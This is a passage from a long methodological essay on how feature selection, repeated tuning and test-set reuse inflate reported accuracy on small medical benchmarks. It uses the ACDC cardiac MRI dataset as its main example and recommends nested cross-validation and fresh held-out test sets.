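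Combining features raises the measured accuracy further. If the nine luckiest coins vote on each patient, the majority is right for nearly 80 of the 100 patients. With the 25 luckiest coins, it is right for about 86. A search that adds coins one at a time reaches these scores with fewer coins, because it can pick each new coin for being right about patients the earlier coins got wrong. All of these votes are right half the time on new patients.

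Cross-validation does not help if it starts after the coins are chosen, because each test patient's data were already used to choose them. Suppose the researcher uses leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on 99 patients, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for all 100. A simple vote of the nine chosen coins has no parameters to fit, so it gives the same answer for each patient as before, and the cross-validated accuracy is still nearly 80%.

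Researchers learned how choosing features inflates accuracy from gene-expression studies, which measured thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* explains that using all the data to select genes and build a model leaves no independent data for estimating the model's error. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, credit three earlier groups with showing that choosing genes using all the patients and then cross-validating can produce error rates near zero on data in which the classes do not differ.

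Varma and Simon then found a subtler version of the fault. They generated at least 1,000 artificial datasets, each with 40 patients in two equal classes and 6,000 random gene measurements per patient. They used a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and correctly chose the best three genes afresh each time they left a patient out. But they also tried many values of the classifier's two settings and kept the pair with the lowest leave-one-out error. In 38% of the datasets that error was under 30%, so the classifier appeared to be more than 70% accurate, even though it did no better than chance on fresh data.

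### Cetin's 567 features

The 567 in the coin example is the number of features in the radiomics entry to the ACDC competition. In *A Radiomics Approach to Computer-Aided Diagnosis with Cardiac Cine-MRI*, Cetin and colleagues computed 188 shape, brightness and texture measurements for each of three structures (the left ventricle, the right ventricle and the heart muscle), using both end-diastole and end-systole. Height, weight and the time between the two frames brought the total to 567 features for 100 training patients.

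They narrowed down the 567 features by sequential forward selection. The search starts with the single feature that gives the best accuracy, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining feature works best with those already chosen, stopping when another feature would lower the accuracy. In the standard form of this search, reaching ten features means scoring 567 + 566 + … + 558 = 5,625 different sets. Neha and Shukla (2026), in *Radiomics in Medical Imaging*, warn that wrappers, which judge features by a classifier's own results, are more prone to overfitting when there are few patients.

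| Features | Patients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 567 | 100 training patients, leave-one-out | 84% |
| Conventional clinical measurements only | same | 86% |
| Best single feature | same | 62% |
| Best three found by the search | same | 91% |
| Best five | same | 94% |
| Best ten | same | 100% |
| Competition entry | 50 hidden test patients | 92% |

Cetin and colleagues used leave-one-out accuracy both to guide the feature search and as their reported result. They give a single list of ten features for all 100 patients, so they did not repeat the search each time they left a patient out. Every patient therefore helped choose the features later used to classify that patient. They also used this accuracy to decide to stop at ten features, since it fell when the search added more. Two other searches also reached high accuracy, one with 32 shape features (100%) and one with 13 brightness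 and texture features (98%).

On the hidden test set, the method then classified 46 of 50 patients correctly. Chance would not usually produce a drop from 100% to 92%. If the true accuracy were the same for both groups, all four errors would fall among the 50 test patients, and none among the 100 training patients, only about 1% of the time. But selection may not explain the whole drop. The training features came from outlines that an expert drew by hand. For the test patients, Cetin and colleagues planned to fit a standard model of the heart to each image and correct the result by hand, and they said they still had to assess variation in such outlines. The competition entry may also have used a somewhat different set of features from the published ten.

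The search probably helped. Accuracy on the hidden patients was higher than the 84% the classifier reached with all 567 features, although 50 patients are too few to be sure. 567 inputs are far too many for a classifier with 100 patients, so cutting them to ten is sensible. Bernard and colleagues describe the selection as a way to prevent overfitting. It does prevent one kind, but the search itself can also overfit, and this can't be detected from the search's own score.

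Later papers give different training accuracies for Cetin's method. *Explainable cardiac pathology classification on cine MRI with motion characterization* lists 100%, with a note that this came from forward selection and leave-one-out, while Comte and colleagues give 96%. The results table of Bernard and colleagues contains only test accuracies, but the paper by Cetin and colleagues supports 100%. It reports 96% only for versions of the classifier with one of the ten features removed. Using the lower figure makes the drop from training to test look like four points instead of eight.

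Cetin and colleagues called their study preliminary, small and controlled, and in their conclusion they treated the perfect score as a reason to test the model on larger and more varied data. Their competition entry provided part of that test, because it was scored against labels they did not have.

### Comte's 22 features

Comte and colleagues also started with many features. They estimated two kinds of stiffness (resistance to changes of shape and resistance to changes of volume) in six regions of the image, at end-diastole and end-systole, and summarised each with four statistics, giving 2 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 96 features. They added volumes and measurements of how far the tissue moves.

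Comte and colleagues search in the opposite direction from Cetin, starting with all the features and removing one at a time. After each removal, they retrain the classifier and compute its accuracy. If the accuracy is at least as high as the best so far, the feature stays out, and otherwise it goes back in. When a full round of removals brings no improvement, they go through the discarded features and restore any whose return does not lower the best accuracy. They ran this search with each of their five classifiers and list 22 selected features for the winning logistic regression.

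The published algorithm includes the step "Compute classification accuracy" but does not specify which patients to use, and the meaning of the perfect score depends on that.

If the search used only the training patients, the 98% training score is inflated by an unknown amount, as Cetin's 100% was. The 100% test score would be free of that bias, so the interval from the previous section would apply, and the true accuracy for patients like those in ACDC would probably be above 92.9%. The choice among the five classifiers would add little doubt, because logistic regression also came first on the training set, so a group that never looked at the test scores would have picked it too.

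If the search used the 50 test patients, it chose features to maximise the same score that the paper reports as 100%. The first round alone would have scored those patients at least 96 times, making the interval meaningless. The training score would then be less biased, provided that it comes from cross-validation, because the training patients would have had much less influence on the choice of features. If the search used both sets, both scores would be biased. The paper does not show which patients the search used, and one more sentence in the description of the algorithm would clarify this.

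Comte and colleagues also removed each of the 22 features in turn and scored the classifier again. Test accuracy fell from 100% in 21 of the 22 cases. Removing either of two ratios that describe how far parts of the left ventricle move lowered it to 90%, or five errors among the 50 test patients. Validation accuracy was 98% with all the features and at most 97% with any one removed. Across the 22 removals, accuracy averaged 95.7% on the test set and 96.2% in validation, so removing a single feature from the perfect classifier led to about two errors in 50 on average.

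Comte and colleagues read the table as evidence that the stiffness measurements add complementary information. They may well do so, since a feature can be useless alone but useful in combination with others. Height alone classified 18% of Cetin's patients correctly, slightly worse than guessing, yet removing it lowered accuracy by nine points. Cetin and colleagues give the good reason that a volume means little without the size of the body. The reason is harder to find for some of Comte's features. For example, the spread of estimated stiffness in the tissue around the heart classifies 14% of the test patients correctly by itself, but removing it adds two errors.

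A search also keeps features that happened to correct the classification of one or two patients. Measuring how accuracy changes when each feature is removed can't distinguish these from generally useful features if the search used the same patients. If the search did not use the test patients, the test results are real evidence for the features. Even then, a score of 100% can only stay the same or fall, so small random changes in the classifier can affect the score only by lowering it.

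Comte et al. also trained the classifier on random subsets of the patients. They found accuracy above 70% with only 20 patients and above 80% with 30, which they took as a sign that the method could work where data are scarce. But all of these classifiers used the same 22 features, which the search had already picked using many more patients. A hospital with only 20 patients would have to choose its features using only those 20, and it should expect lower accuracy.

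*Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* advises against reporting only the best result from many attempts, because doing so creates a considerable bias of its own. Comte and colleagues rightly report all five of their classifiers in the results table, but their abstract gives only the best one.

### How large the bias gets

Experiments that measured this bias mostly use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier ranks a sick patient above a healthy one.

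Suppose a model gives three sick patients scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two healthy patients scores of 0.55 and 0.2. AUC is the share of sick-healthy pairs in which the sick patient scores higher. That is true of five of the six pairs here, all except 0.4 against 0.55, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Accuracy depends on a cut-off. If everyone above 0.5 counts as sick, three of the five patients get the right label (60%), and with a cut-off of 0.6, four do (80%). Researchers like AUC for comparing methods because it is the same whatever the cut-off, but a bias of 0.1 in AUC is therefore not the same as ten points of accuracy.

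*Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes a more severe and a less severe version of the fault. In the more severe version, researchers choose features on all the patients and then cross-validate, as with the coins. In the less severe version, they build several sets of features from training patients, score each set on validation patients, and report the best score. Aydin Demircioğlu, a radiology researcher in Essen, has measured both.

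*Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* (Demircioğlu, 2021) compares two ways of choosing features on ten public radiomics datasets, nearly all of them on cancer. Features were chosen either once on the whole dataset before ten-fold cross-validation, or again within each fold using only the training patients. The study combined seven selection methods with seven classifiers, fitting more than 50,000 models, and compared the best model from each approach on each dataset. Choosing features beforehand raised the measured AUC on all ten datasets, by between 0.02 and 0.15, and raised measured accuracy by up to 17 percentage points.

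The largest gain in accuracy came from a prostate cancer dataset with 7,105 features and 100 patients, the same number of patients as in ACDC's training set. The wrong order of steps gave a perfect AUC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 98%, while the right order gave 0.85 and 81%. The AUC in the dataset's original publication was 0.88. A routine analysis with one misplaced step can therefore produce a near-perfect score on 100 patients.

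The bias was larger in datasets with more features per patient. In the only dataset with clearly more patients than features (262 patients and 117 features), the gain in AUC was within the range of chance and accuracy did not rise. Demircioğlu considers the figures a lower estimate, partly because the study tuned only a few of the classifiers' settings.

In *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, Demircioğlu (2026) studied the milder fault on 32 datasets, each with more than 100 patients. For each dataset, he held out half of the patients and used the other half to compare at least 72 combinations of selection method, number of features and classifier. He correctly selected features inside the folds. He then kept the combination with the best score and compared that score with its result on the held-out patients. He repeated this ten times per dataset, and the table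 gives some of the averages.

| How the score was computed | Reported AUC | AUC on patients put aside | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 10-fold, fold models averaged | 0.763 | 0.635 | 0.128 |
| Simple 5-fold, winner retrained | 0.754 | 0.662 | 0.092 |
| Simple 5-fold repeated five times, winner retrained | 0.731 | 0.669 | 0.062 |
| 5-fold with a separate held-out set, winner retrained | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.002 |
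| Nested cross-validation, winner retrained | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.000 |

In the rows where he retrained the winner, the AUC on the held-out patients hardly changes. The scoring method affected the classifiers' estimated performance but had almost no effect on their actual performance.

These figures do not apply directly to ACDC. The radiomics tasks were hard, with a typical true AUC of about 0.66, and chance has more influence on results when the signal is weak. *Improving the Robustness of Variable Selection and Predictive Performance* reports that the bias in its simulations was also most evident when the signal was weak or the sample was small. When Demircioğlu repeated the experiment on 110 general datasets with few features and a typical AUC of 0.89, the simple method's bias was about 0.008.

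ACDC lies somewhere in between. Its signal is strong, since Cetin's classifier reached 86% with ordinary clinical measurements, and the accuracy of a classifier that is truly right 92% of the time can be overstated by at most eight points. But Cetin's search had more room to inflate accuracy, because it compared thousands of feature sets, while Demircioğlu compared a much shorter list of recipes. The best evidence about ACDC itself is the fall in Cetin's accuracy from 100% to 92%, though the doubt about the outlines applies to it.

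### Nested cross-validation

The remedy is to treat the search as part of the training. Every choice that depends on the diagnoses has to happen without the patients who will supply the score. Nested cross-validation does this with one cross-validation inside another. For ACDC's 100 training patients it would go like this:

1. Divide the patients into five groups of 20, with four from each class, and lock one group away.
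2. Run the whole search on the other 80: choose the features, tune the settings and pick the classifier. If the search needs accuracies to compare its candidates, compute them by cross-validation within the 80.
3. Train the winning combination on all 80 and score it once on the 20 patients locked away.
4. Repeat this with each of the other groups locked away in turn, so that every patient is scored once by a classifier that they had no part in choosing.
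5. Report the accuracy over the 100 patients. To get a classifier for actual use, run the same search once more on all 100.

The result of nested cross-validation describes the whole procedure rather than one list of features. The five searches will usually pick somewhat different features, and a feature that appears in only one list was probably selected by chance. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the idea to the statistician Stone, who pointed out that choosing a model and assessing it are separate tasks that need separate cross-validations. In Varma and Simon's random gene data, nested cross-validation gave error rates very close to those on fresh data.

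The usual objection to nested cross-validation is that it takes too much computing time, and Demircioğlu notes that radiomics groups rarely use it for this reason. On ACDC the extra time is small. Cetin's search needed about 5,625 × 100 = 562,500 small classifiers. A nested version with leave-one-out inside each group of 80 patients needs 5 × 5,625 × 80 = 2.25 million, four times as many, but a support vector machine with ten features and 80 patients trains in a tiny fraction of a second.

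A held-out test set is a simpler way to avoid this bias, provided that the group makes all its choices before looking at the test data. ACDC's 50 test patients served as a held-out set while the organisers withheld the labels. Demircioğlu found held-out sets about as unbiased as nested cross-validation, but their scores varied somewhat more from one split to the next. Neither method prevents bias if a group sees a disappointing score, changes its search and starts again with the same patients.

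### Few features, chosen for a reason

Some groups avoid the problem by choosing features for medical reasons instead of searching for them. A cardiologist knows without trying 566 alternatives that ejection fraction helps to identify a weak ventricle, so the choice doesn't depend on a lucky score.

Zheng and colleagues built their 2018 classifier this way. It uses nine features to check in turn for an abnormal right ventricle, a thickened heart, a dilated heart and an infarction, starting with the easiest check. Each check is a separate logistic regression with at most three features, and the whole model has 14 parameters, counting weights and constants. Comte's logistic regression, in its usual form, has 22 weights and a constant for each of five diagnoses, or 115 parameters fitted to 100 patients.

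| Question | Features | Why Zheng and colleagues chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal right ventricle? | Right ventricle's volume and ejection fraction; ratio of right to left ventricle volume | The first two define the class; most such patients have a disproportionately large right ventricle |
| Thickened heart? | Left ejection fraction; greatest wall thickness; ratio of muscle to cavity volume | The first two define the class; the ratio is unusually high in most of these patients |
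| Dilated heart? | Left ventricle's volume at end-systole; two measures of how unevenly the wall moves | Dilated hearts stay large and barely move, while infarcted ones move unevenly |
| Infarction? | Left ejection fraction | It is enough to separate infarction from normal |

The model was right for 95 of the 100 training patients (95%) in five-fold cross-validation and for 47 of the 50 test patients (94%). Cetin's scores fell by eight points between the same two sets.

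A small model also lets its makers examine each mistake. One of the five misclassified training patients was labeled as having a thickened heart, but had a normal ejection fraction and a greatest wall thickness that the program measured at 14.7 mm, so the heart looked normal. The weights make medical sense too. For the infarction question, the model only checks whether the ejection fraction is below 46.7%.

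Choosing features by hand still leaves some room for bias, because the people choosing have seen the data. Zheng and colleagues added the two volume ratios after noticing that they were high in most patients of the relevant class. They designed the measures of uneven motion to separate dilated from infarcted hearts after studying typical examples from the dataset. They set the strength of the penalty on large weights by trying different values. These choices all used the training patients, so the 95% accuracy may be slightly high.

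Choosing features made only a small difference here. With the volume at end-systole as its only feature, the question about dilated hearts produced four errors among the 60 training patients it applied to, and adding both measures of motion reduced that to two. A single comparison that gains two patients gives far fewer chances for a lucky result than 5,625 comparisons do, and the 94% came from patients whose diagnoses Zheng and colleagues had never seen.

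## What happens when the same fifty patients are scored again and again?

A held-out test set stops protecting against bias once researchers look at the score, change the model and score it again on the same patients. Test-set reuse, which means scoring many models or versions on the same test patients and keeping the best, inflates scores in two ways. Every score depends partly on luck, so the highest of many is usually a lucky one. Each score also reveals a little about the test patients, which researchers can use, knowingly or not, when they design the next version.

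### The highest of many scores

The best of many programs benefits from luck, just as the best of many features generated by coin tosses does. In *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) calculate that one entrant guessing 20 coin tosses has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but if 1,000 entrants guess independently, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them does.

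A program with a true accuracy of 96% gets all 50 ACDC test patients right with probability 0.96^50, or 13%. If 20 independent programs all have this accuracy, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.87^20, or 94%. With five programs, the chance is about 50%. On average, the best of the 20 scores is 99.9%, almost four points above the programs' true accuracy.

Real programs do not make independent errors. ACDC programs learn from the same 100 patients and rely on much the same volumes and wall thicknesses, so they tend to misclassify the same unusual hearts. If all 20 programs made identical errors, the chance that at least one scored 100% would stay at 13%, the same as for one program. As an intermediate case, suppose that all 20 programs misclassify the same 2% of patients and that their remaining errors are independent. The chance that none of those patients is among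 the 50 test patients is 0.98^50, or 36%. When none is, at least one of the 20 programs is almost certain to score 100%.

| Share of each program's errors that all 20 make | Chance that at least one of 20 scores 50 out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| A quarter | 60% |
| Half | 36% |
| Three quarters | 22% |
| All | 13% |

Mania, Miller and colleagues measured this kind of overlap on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). Across all 2,145 pairs of 66 programs, the two programs were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of the photographs, against 62% if their errors had been independent. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated a similar degree of overlap among 1,000 programs, each 90% accurate, on 3,000 test cases. The best score averaged 91.7% without overlap and 91.4% with it, so overlap removed only about a fifth of the bias.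 In their model, some cases are harder for every program but none is impossible, so each program still has its own chance of getting lucky.

The table describes test sets that researchers might have drawn. Three groups have reported 50 out of 50 on the actual ACDC test set, so it contains no patient whom every program misclassifies. Repeated attempts on it therefore succeed more often than the lower rows suggest.

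### Khened's second attempt

Khened and colleagues classified 48 of 50 patients correctly in the 2017 competition and all 50 on the later leaderboard. Their competition paper, *Densely Connected Fully Convolutional Network for Short-Axis Cardiac Cine MR Image*, describes a single random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote. It reached 90% accuracy on a tenth of the training set, or nine of ten patients. For the later version, they improved the network that outlines the heart, replaced the forest with a vote among four classifiers, and added the second-stage classifier that rechecks infarcted and dilated hearts by wall thickness.

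The change was probably a real improvement. The second stage has a medical rationale, and the small neural network that Khened and colleagues chose for it told the two diseases apart with 97% accuracy in cross-validation on the 40 training patients who had one of them. The six other single classifiers they tried scored 82% to 88%. Some of that lead may be luck, since they chose the network by the same scores.

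The leaderboard score adds little to this. On all five classes, Khened's best classifiers reached 96% to 97% in five-fold cross-validation, before the second stage. A program with a true accuracy of 97% gets exactly 48 of 50 test patients right about 26% of the time and all 50 about 22% of the time. Both of Khened's test scores are therefore ordinary results for a program that never improved. They are also consistent with a rise in true accuracy from 96% to 99%, and 50 patients are too few to tell which happened.

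The number of attempts matters too. Khened's results table lists the 100% as a post-conference leaderboard score but doesn't give the number of submissions. It compares this later attempt with the first attempts of Isensee's and Wolterink's groups, which scored 92% and 86% in the competition itself.

Other teams also seem to have submitted more than once, at least for the outlining task. In the final leaderboard from CREATIS, Isensee's outlines of the full right ventricle differ from the expert's by 8.8 mm at the worst point, on average, compared with 10.1 mm in the table that Khened and colleagues published in 2018. Clément Zotti, another entrant, appears under two user names with different scores.

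### Working out the diagnoses from the scores

An entrant who sees only scores can still work out the hidden diagnoses. Suppose a program gets 48 patients right, and cross-validation has shown that it confuses infarcted and dilated hearts. The entrant changes one patient's label from infarcted to dilated and submits the list again. If the score rises to 49, the new label is right, and if it falls to 47, the old one was. About 20 test patients are in these two classes, so about 20 extra submissions would give a perfect score without improving the program.

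*Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* examines a contest whose leaderboard showed scores to five digits, based on predicted probabilities. One participant used those digits to identify the diagnosis of all 198 patients in the public test set and shared the method during the contest. Several others repeated it and got perfect scores. Nothing suggests that an ACDC entrant did this.

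Ordinary tuning can have a similar effect. Elhalawani, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology*, describe a contest they organised to predict from CT scans whether a throat cancer was linked to the human papillomavirus. They split 165 test patients into two halves, one for a public leaderboard and one for a private ranking that entrants could not see. Each team could submit twice a day. The team that led the public leaderboard had a perfect AUC of 1.0 but came last on the private half with 0.52, which is close to guessing. The eventual winner scored 0.92 on the private half. Only about a dozen patients in each half had tumours without the virus, so every AUC was imprecise, but imprecision alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 1.0 to 0.52.

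### Choosing when to stop training

A neural network learns in epochs, each a single pass through the training data, and its accuracy on other patients goes up and down between epochs. A researcher who tests the network after every epoch and reports the best result has reused the test patients dozens of times in a single training run.

Mo, Wang and colleagues measured the effect on ACDC in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Contribution of Learned Myocardial Motion Beyond Volumetric Indices* (November 2026). They trained networks on heart motion for up to 120 epochs, using five-fold cross-validation on the 100 training patients. They then calculated accuracy both from the last epoch and from whichever epoch did best on the held-out fold. Choosing the best epoch raised accuracy by 1.7 to 22.5 percentage points, depending on the run.

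Some of this gain may be genuine, because a network can get worse if it trains for too long. But in the three-class version of the task, each held-out fold has only 12 patients, so a single lucky diagnosis adds more than eight percentage points to that fold's accuracy.

Accuracy from the best epoch can be misleading. Mo and colleagues kept the part of the network that measures motion switched off for the first 20 epochs, so the classifier received no motion information during that time. They repeated the five folds with three random seeds, giving 15 folds for each design. On the three-class task, for designs that also used clinical measurements such as ejection fraction, the best epoch was among those first 20 in 11 to 13 of the 15 folds. A paper that reported the accuracies from those epochs would credit motion-based diagnosis to a network that had not yet received any motion information.

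Mo and colleagues report results from the last epoch for this reason. They still used the held-out fold for early stopping, a milder form of the same fault, and this cut training short in 369 of 390 folds.

The usual way to avoid the problem is to choose the epoch with a third group of patients. Khened and colleagues developed their outlining network by dividing ACDC's training patients into 70% for learning, 15% for choosing the epoch and 15% for testing.

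### After the labels became public

When groups had to submit their predictions to the organisers' website, the submissions left some record. Now that CREATIS has released the test labels, a group can score thousands of versions of its program on its own computer. No server counts or limits the attempts, and an outsider cannot tell whether a group scored its program once or after every training epoch.

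The scores published since then don't show that Huang, Tsai, Comte or their colleagues tuned their programs on the test patients. But the organisers no longer keep the diagnoses secret, as they did in 2018, so readers of a 2025 paper have to rely on its description of the method, which often omits how the program was tuned.

A group that scores its program only once can still benefit from other groups' earlier scores. Huang and Tsai both used the two-stage design that Khened introduced, and one reason to copy it is that it had scored 100% on these 50 patients. If that score was partly luck with those particular hearts, the later programs may have benefited from the same luck. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes the same worry about machine learning as a whole, where a few public datasets guide the design of nearly every new model.

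Selective publication has a similar effect across groups. Suppose 20 groups each build a program with a true accuracy of 96% and score it once on ACDC, and only those that classify at least 49 of the 50 patients correctly publish. On average, eight groups would publish, with a mean reported accuracy of about 98.6%. Even if each group reported its score honestly, the published results would overstate the true accuracy by more than two points.

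Unpublished attempts are hard to count, but *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) cites a survey of 410 widely downloaded computer science papers. Of those that ran significance tests, 97% reported a significant result, which is hard to believe unless many failures went unpublished. The paper also notes that medical imaging groups often reuse the same datasets, which raises the risk that some algorithm does well by chance. Zheng, Slobodzian and their colleagues did publish lower scores on ACDC, so not all weaker results are missing.

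### What large competitions show

Most of the evidence suggests that years of reuse have not ruined the popular benchmarks, though many researchers expected it to. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, on which entrants can see their scores, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. If entrants had overfitted to the public part, their private scores would be clearly lower than their public ones.

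Roelofs and colleagues found that in competitions scored by accuracy, public scores generally agreed closely with scores on held-out data, even where entrants had made up to 35,000 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions, the public score was sometimes too high, but only by about one percentage point. The researchers concluded that their results "cast doubt on the standard narrative" about test-set reuse, and they questioned whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable. Similarly, when models were tested on new ImageNet photographs, accuracy dropped by around ten points but the models' ranking barely changed. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls the absence of serious overfitting a deep surprise.

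This is good evidence, and it should reassure anyone who works with large test sets. The four accuracy competitions that Roelofs and colleagues examined most closely had between about 3,000 and 530,000 public test cases. Five accuracy competitions had unusually large gaps between the public and private scores. One of these had a non-random split, and the other four had few test cases or few subjects: a public set of 90 cases, private sets of 100 and 209, and brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues do not count these gaps as overfitting, partly because they shrank among the very best submissions. But they say a very small test set is noisier and easier to exploit, and they suggest a reasonable minimum of 10,000 cases, which is 200 times the size of ACDC's test set.

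The random error in a score shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. For a program with a true accuracy of 96%, the standard deviation of the score is 2.8 points on 50 patients and 0.2 points on 10,000. If 20 independent programs all have this true accuracy, the best score among them averages 99.9% on 50 patients and about 96.4% on 10,000.

Mania and colleagues calculated that about 257,000 models could be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a 95% chance that every score would be within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. That figure doesn't even allow for models making similar errors, which would raise it. On ACDC's fifty test patients, a single model fails to meet the same standard. A model with a true accuracy of 96% scores within one point of it only by getting exactly 48 patients right, which happens 28% of the time.

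Medical competitions fall between the two extremes. Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined eight on Kaggle and compared the winner's lead over an entry at the edge of the top 10% with the typical difference between an entry's public and private scores. In five, that difference was larger than the lead. In a sixth, on collapsed lungs, entries scored worse on the private set by more than the winner's lead, a sign of overfitting. Only two winners had a lead clearly larger than the noise.

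### Safeguards

Competition organisers can slow the leak in several ways. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) describes the two that Kaggle mainly relied on, limiting how often a team could submit and rounding the scores it saw. The paper proposes a leaderboard, also called the Ladder, that shows a new score only when it is clearly better than the team's previous best. This hides small random gains, so a team cannot build on them.

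The Ladder is a poor fit for ACDC. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found a weakness in it that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. A strict version, which reports only significant improvements, would also rarely update a team's score. With 50 patients, only a score of 44 or lower is significantly worse than a perfect one, so a team that began at 46 would never see its reported score change.

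A fresh test set is a better remedy, if the organisers keep its labels secret and score each finished program on it once. Elhalawani's group never released the outcomes of its private patients. The group acknowledged that withholding them made the dataset less useful to researchers, but those patients could still be used in future contests. CREATIS, by contrast, released the labels for ACDC's test patients.

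Hidden test sets also become less reliable with repeated scoring. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) calls repeated scoring on a fixed set a "slow information leak". Its example is the ARC Prize, an AI competition whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

Groups that use the public ACDC test set can at least count the model versions they score and widen the confidence interval. The usual correction divides the permitted error by the number of versions. For a perfect score, this reduces the lower limit from 92.9% for one version to (0.025 ÷ 20)^(1/50), or 87.5%, for the best of 20. The corrected limit is valid even if the versions make similar errors, as long as the group chose all 20 before it saw any score.

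The correction is larger when each version depends on the previous score. A score on 50 patients can take 51 values, from 0 to 50, and a group might respond to each by building a different second version. Counting the first version, that makes 52 possible programs, and the lower limit for a perfect score on the second attempt falls to 85.8%. On the third attempt there are 2,653 possible programs and the limit is 79.3%. These are worst cases, since a real group would respond to most scores in much the same way. The correction for a second attempt like Khened's is probably far smaller, but nobody can calculate it.

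Varoquaux and Cheplygina also recommend preregistration, in which researchers write down their question and analysis before they have results. In the strongest form, a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper before the experiments begin, so a disappointing score still gets published. They note that preregistration is hard to apply in machine learning because few studies collect new data. With ACDC, a group can run its experiments first and register the plan afterwards, and nobody could prove it. A preregistered analysis is convincing only when it covers patients whose diagnoses the group could not have seen.

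## What does a correct answer on ACDC mean?

A program's answer for an ACDC patient is correct when it matches the class the organisers assigned. The classes largely follow cut-offs on ejection fraction, chamber volume and wall thickness, and most of the programs calculate these measurements before classifying the patient. A correct answer therefore shows mainly that the program measured the heart accurately enough to put the patient on the right side of a few cut-offs.

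### How the organisers built the classes

The organisers sorted the examinations by medical report and then excluded patients with "ambiguous clinical indices", but Bernard and colleagues don't say how many patients were excluded or exactly what counted as ambiguous.

The table shows their definitions. Volumes and wall thicknesses are measured at end-diastole. Volumes are in millilitres per square metre of body surface area, which can be estimated from the height and weight in the dataset.

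| Class | Left ejection fraction | Left ventricle volume | Wall thickness | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | above 50% | below 90 (men) or 80 (women) | below 12 mm | normal right ventricle; contraction looks normal |
| Previous infarction | below 40% | no limit | no limit | abnormal contraction |
| Dilated cardiomyopathy | below 40% | above 100 | below 12 mm | none |
| Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | above 55% | no limit | above 15 mm in some segments | none |
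| Abnormal right ventricle | usually normal | usually normal | no limit | right volume above 110 (men) or 100 (women), or right ejection fraction below 40% |

These definitions leave gaps. A heart with a normal right ventricle fits none of the five classes if its ejection fraction is between 40% and 50%, or if it pumps well but has a wall 13 mm thick. Patients in these gaps are probably the ones the organisers excluded.

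The definitions also overlap, and ACDC's *Classification rules* gives tie-breaking rules. An enlarged, weak left ventricle is classed as infarction if only some segments of its wall contract abnormally, because a ventricle can enlarge to compensate for the damage. A weak left ventricle with a locally thickened wall is also classed as infarction, since hypertrophic hearts in ACDC must pump well. If both ventricles are enlarged, the patient goes into the dilated class.

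The ACDC organisers define an abnormal right ventricle slightly differently in their paper and on their website. The website's *Database access* page sets one volume limit, 110 mL/m², for both men and women, while the paper's limit for women is lower. A woman whose right ventricle measures 105 mL/m² and pumps well is therefore abnormal under the paper's definition but not the website's.

The labels do not follow the cut-offs exactly, probably because they started as doctors' reports. Zheng, Delingette and Ayache write in *Explainable cardiac pathology classification on cine MRI with motion characterization* that, by their own measurements, the definitions are "only roughly exact". Their classifier got five of the 100 training patients wrong in cross-validation, and all five were borderline. Two were labelled as having an abnormal right ventricle, although its volume, ejection fraction and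 size relative to the left ventricle all looked normal. Two had the infarction label but larger end-systolic volumes than any other patient outside the dilated class, and their walls moved about as evenly as those of dilated hearts. The fifth was the thickened heart whose greatest wall thickness measured 14.7 mm, which is 0.3 mm below the cut-off, or about a fifth of the width of one pixel.

### Two patients worked by hand

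A man who is 180 cm tall and weighs 80 kg has a body surface area of about 2.0 m² by the formula that Bernard and colleagues suggest (0.007184 × 80^0.425 × 180^0.725).

Suppose his left ventricle holds 260 mL when full and 195 mL after contracting. Its ejection fraction is 25%, its full volume is 130 mL per square meter of body surface, its wall is 9 mm thick, and all parts of the wall move equally weakly. The ejection fraction rules out a normal heart and hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. The volume and wall thickness fit dilated cardiomyopathy, and the even weakness rules out infarction under the tie-breaking rule. With a normal right ventricle, he belongs in the dilated class, and a program needs only a few measurements to put him there.

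Suppose a man of the same build has a left ventricle that holds 170 mL when full and 93.5 mL after contracting. Its ejection fraction is 45%, its full volume is 85 mL/m², its wall is 10 mm thick, and his right ventricle is normal. His ejection fraction is too low for the normal and hypertrophic classes and too high for infarction and dilated cardiomyopathy. No ACDC class fits him, although cardiologists would call his ejection fraction mildly reduced and want to know the cause.

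A program trained on ACDC would still have to give him one of the five labels. The last check in Zheng's 2018 classifier, which decides between infarction and normal, computes

score = 7.994 − 17.122 × ejection fraction

and chooses infarction if the score is zero or higher. If the earlier checks all answer no, this man's score is 7.994 − 17.122 × 0.45 = 0.29, so he comes out as having had a heart attack. With an ejection fraction of 48% he would come out as normal. Logistic regression converts a score *s* to a probability with 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*s*), which gives infarction a probability of 57%. The classifier is therefore close to undecided, but the label alone doesn't show this.

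### How far the measurements go

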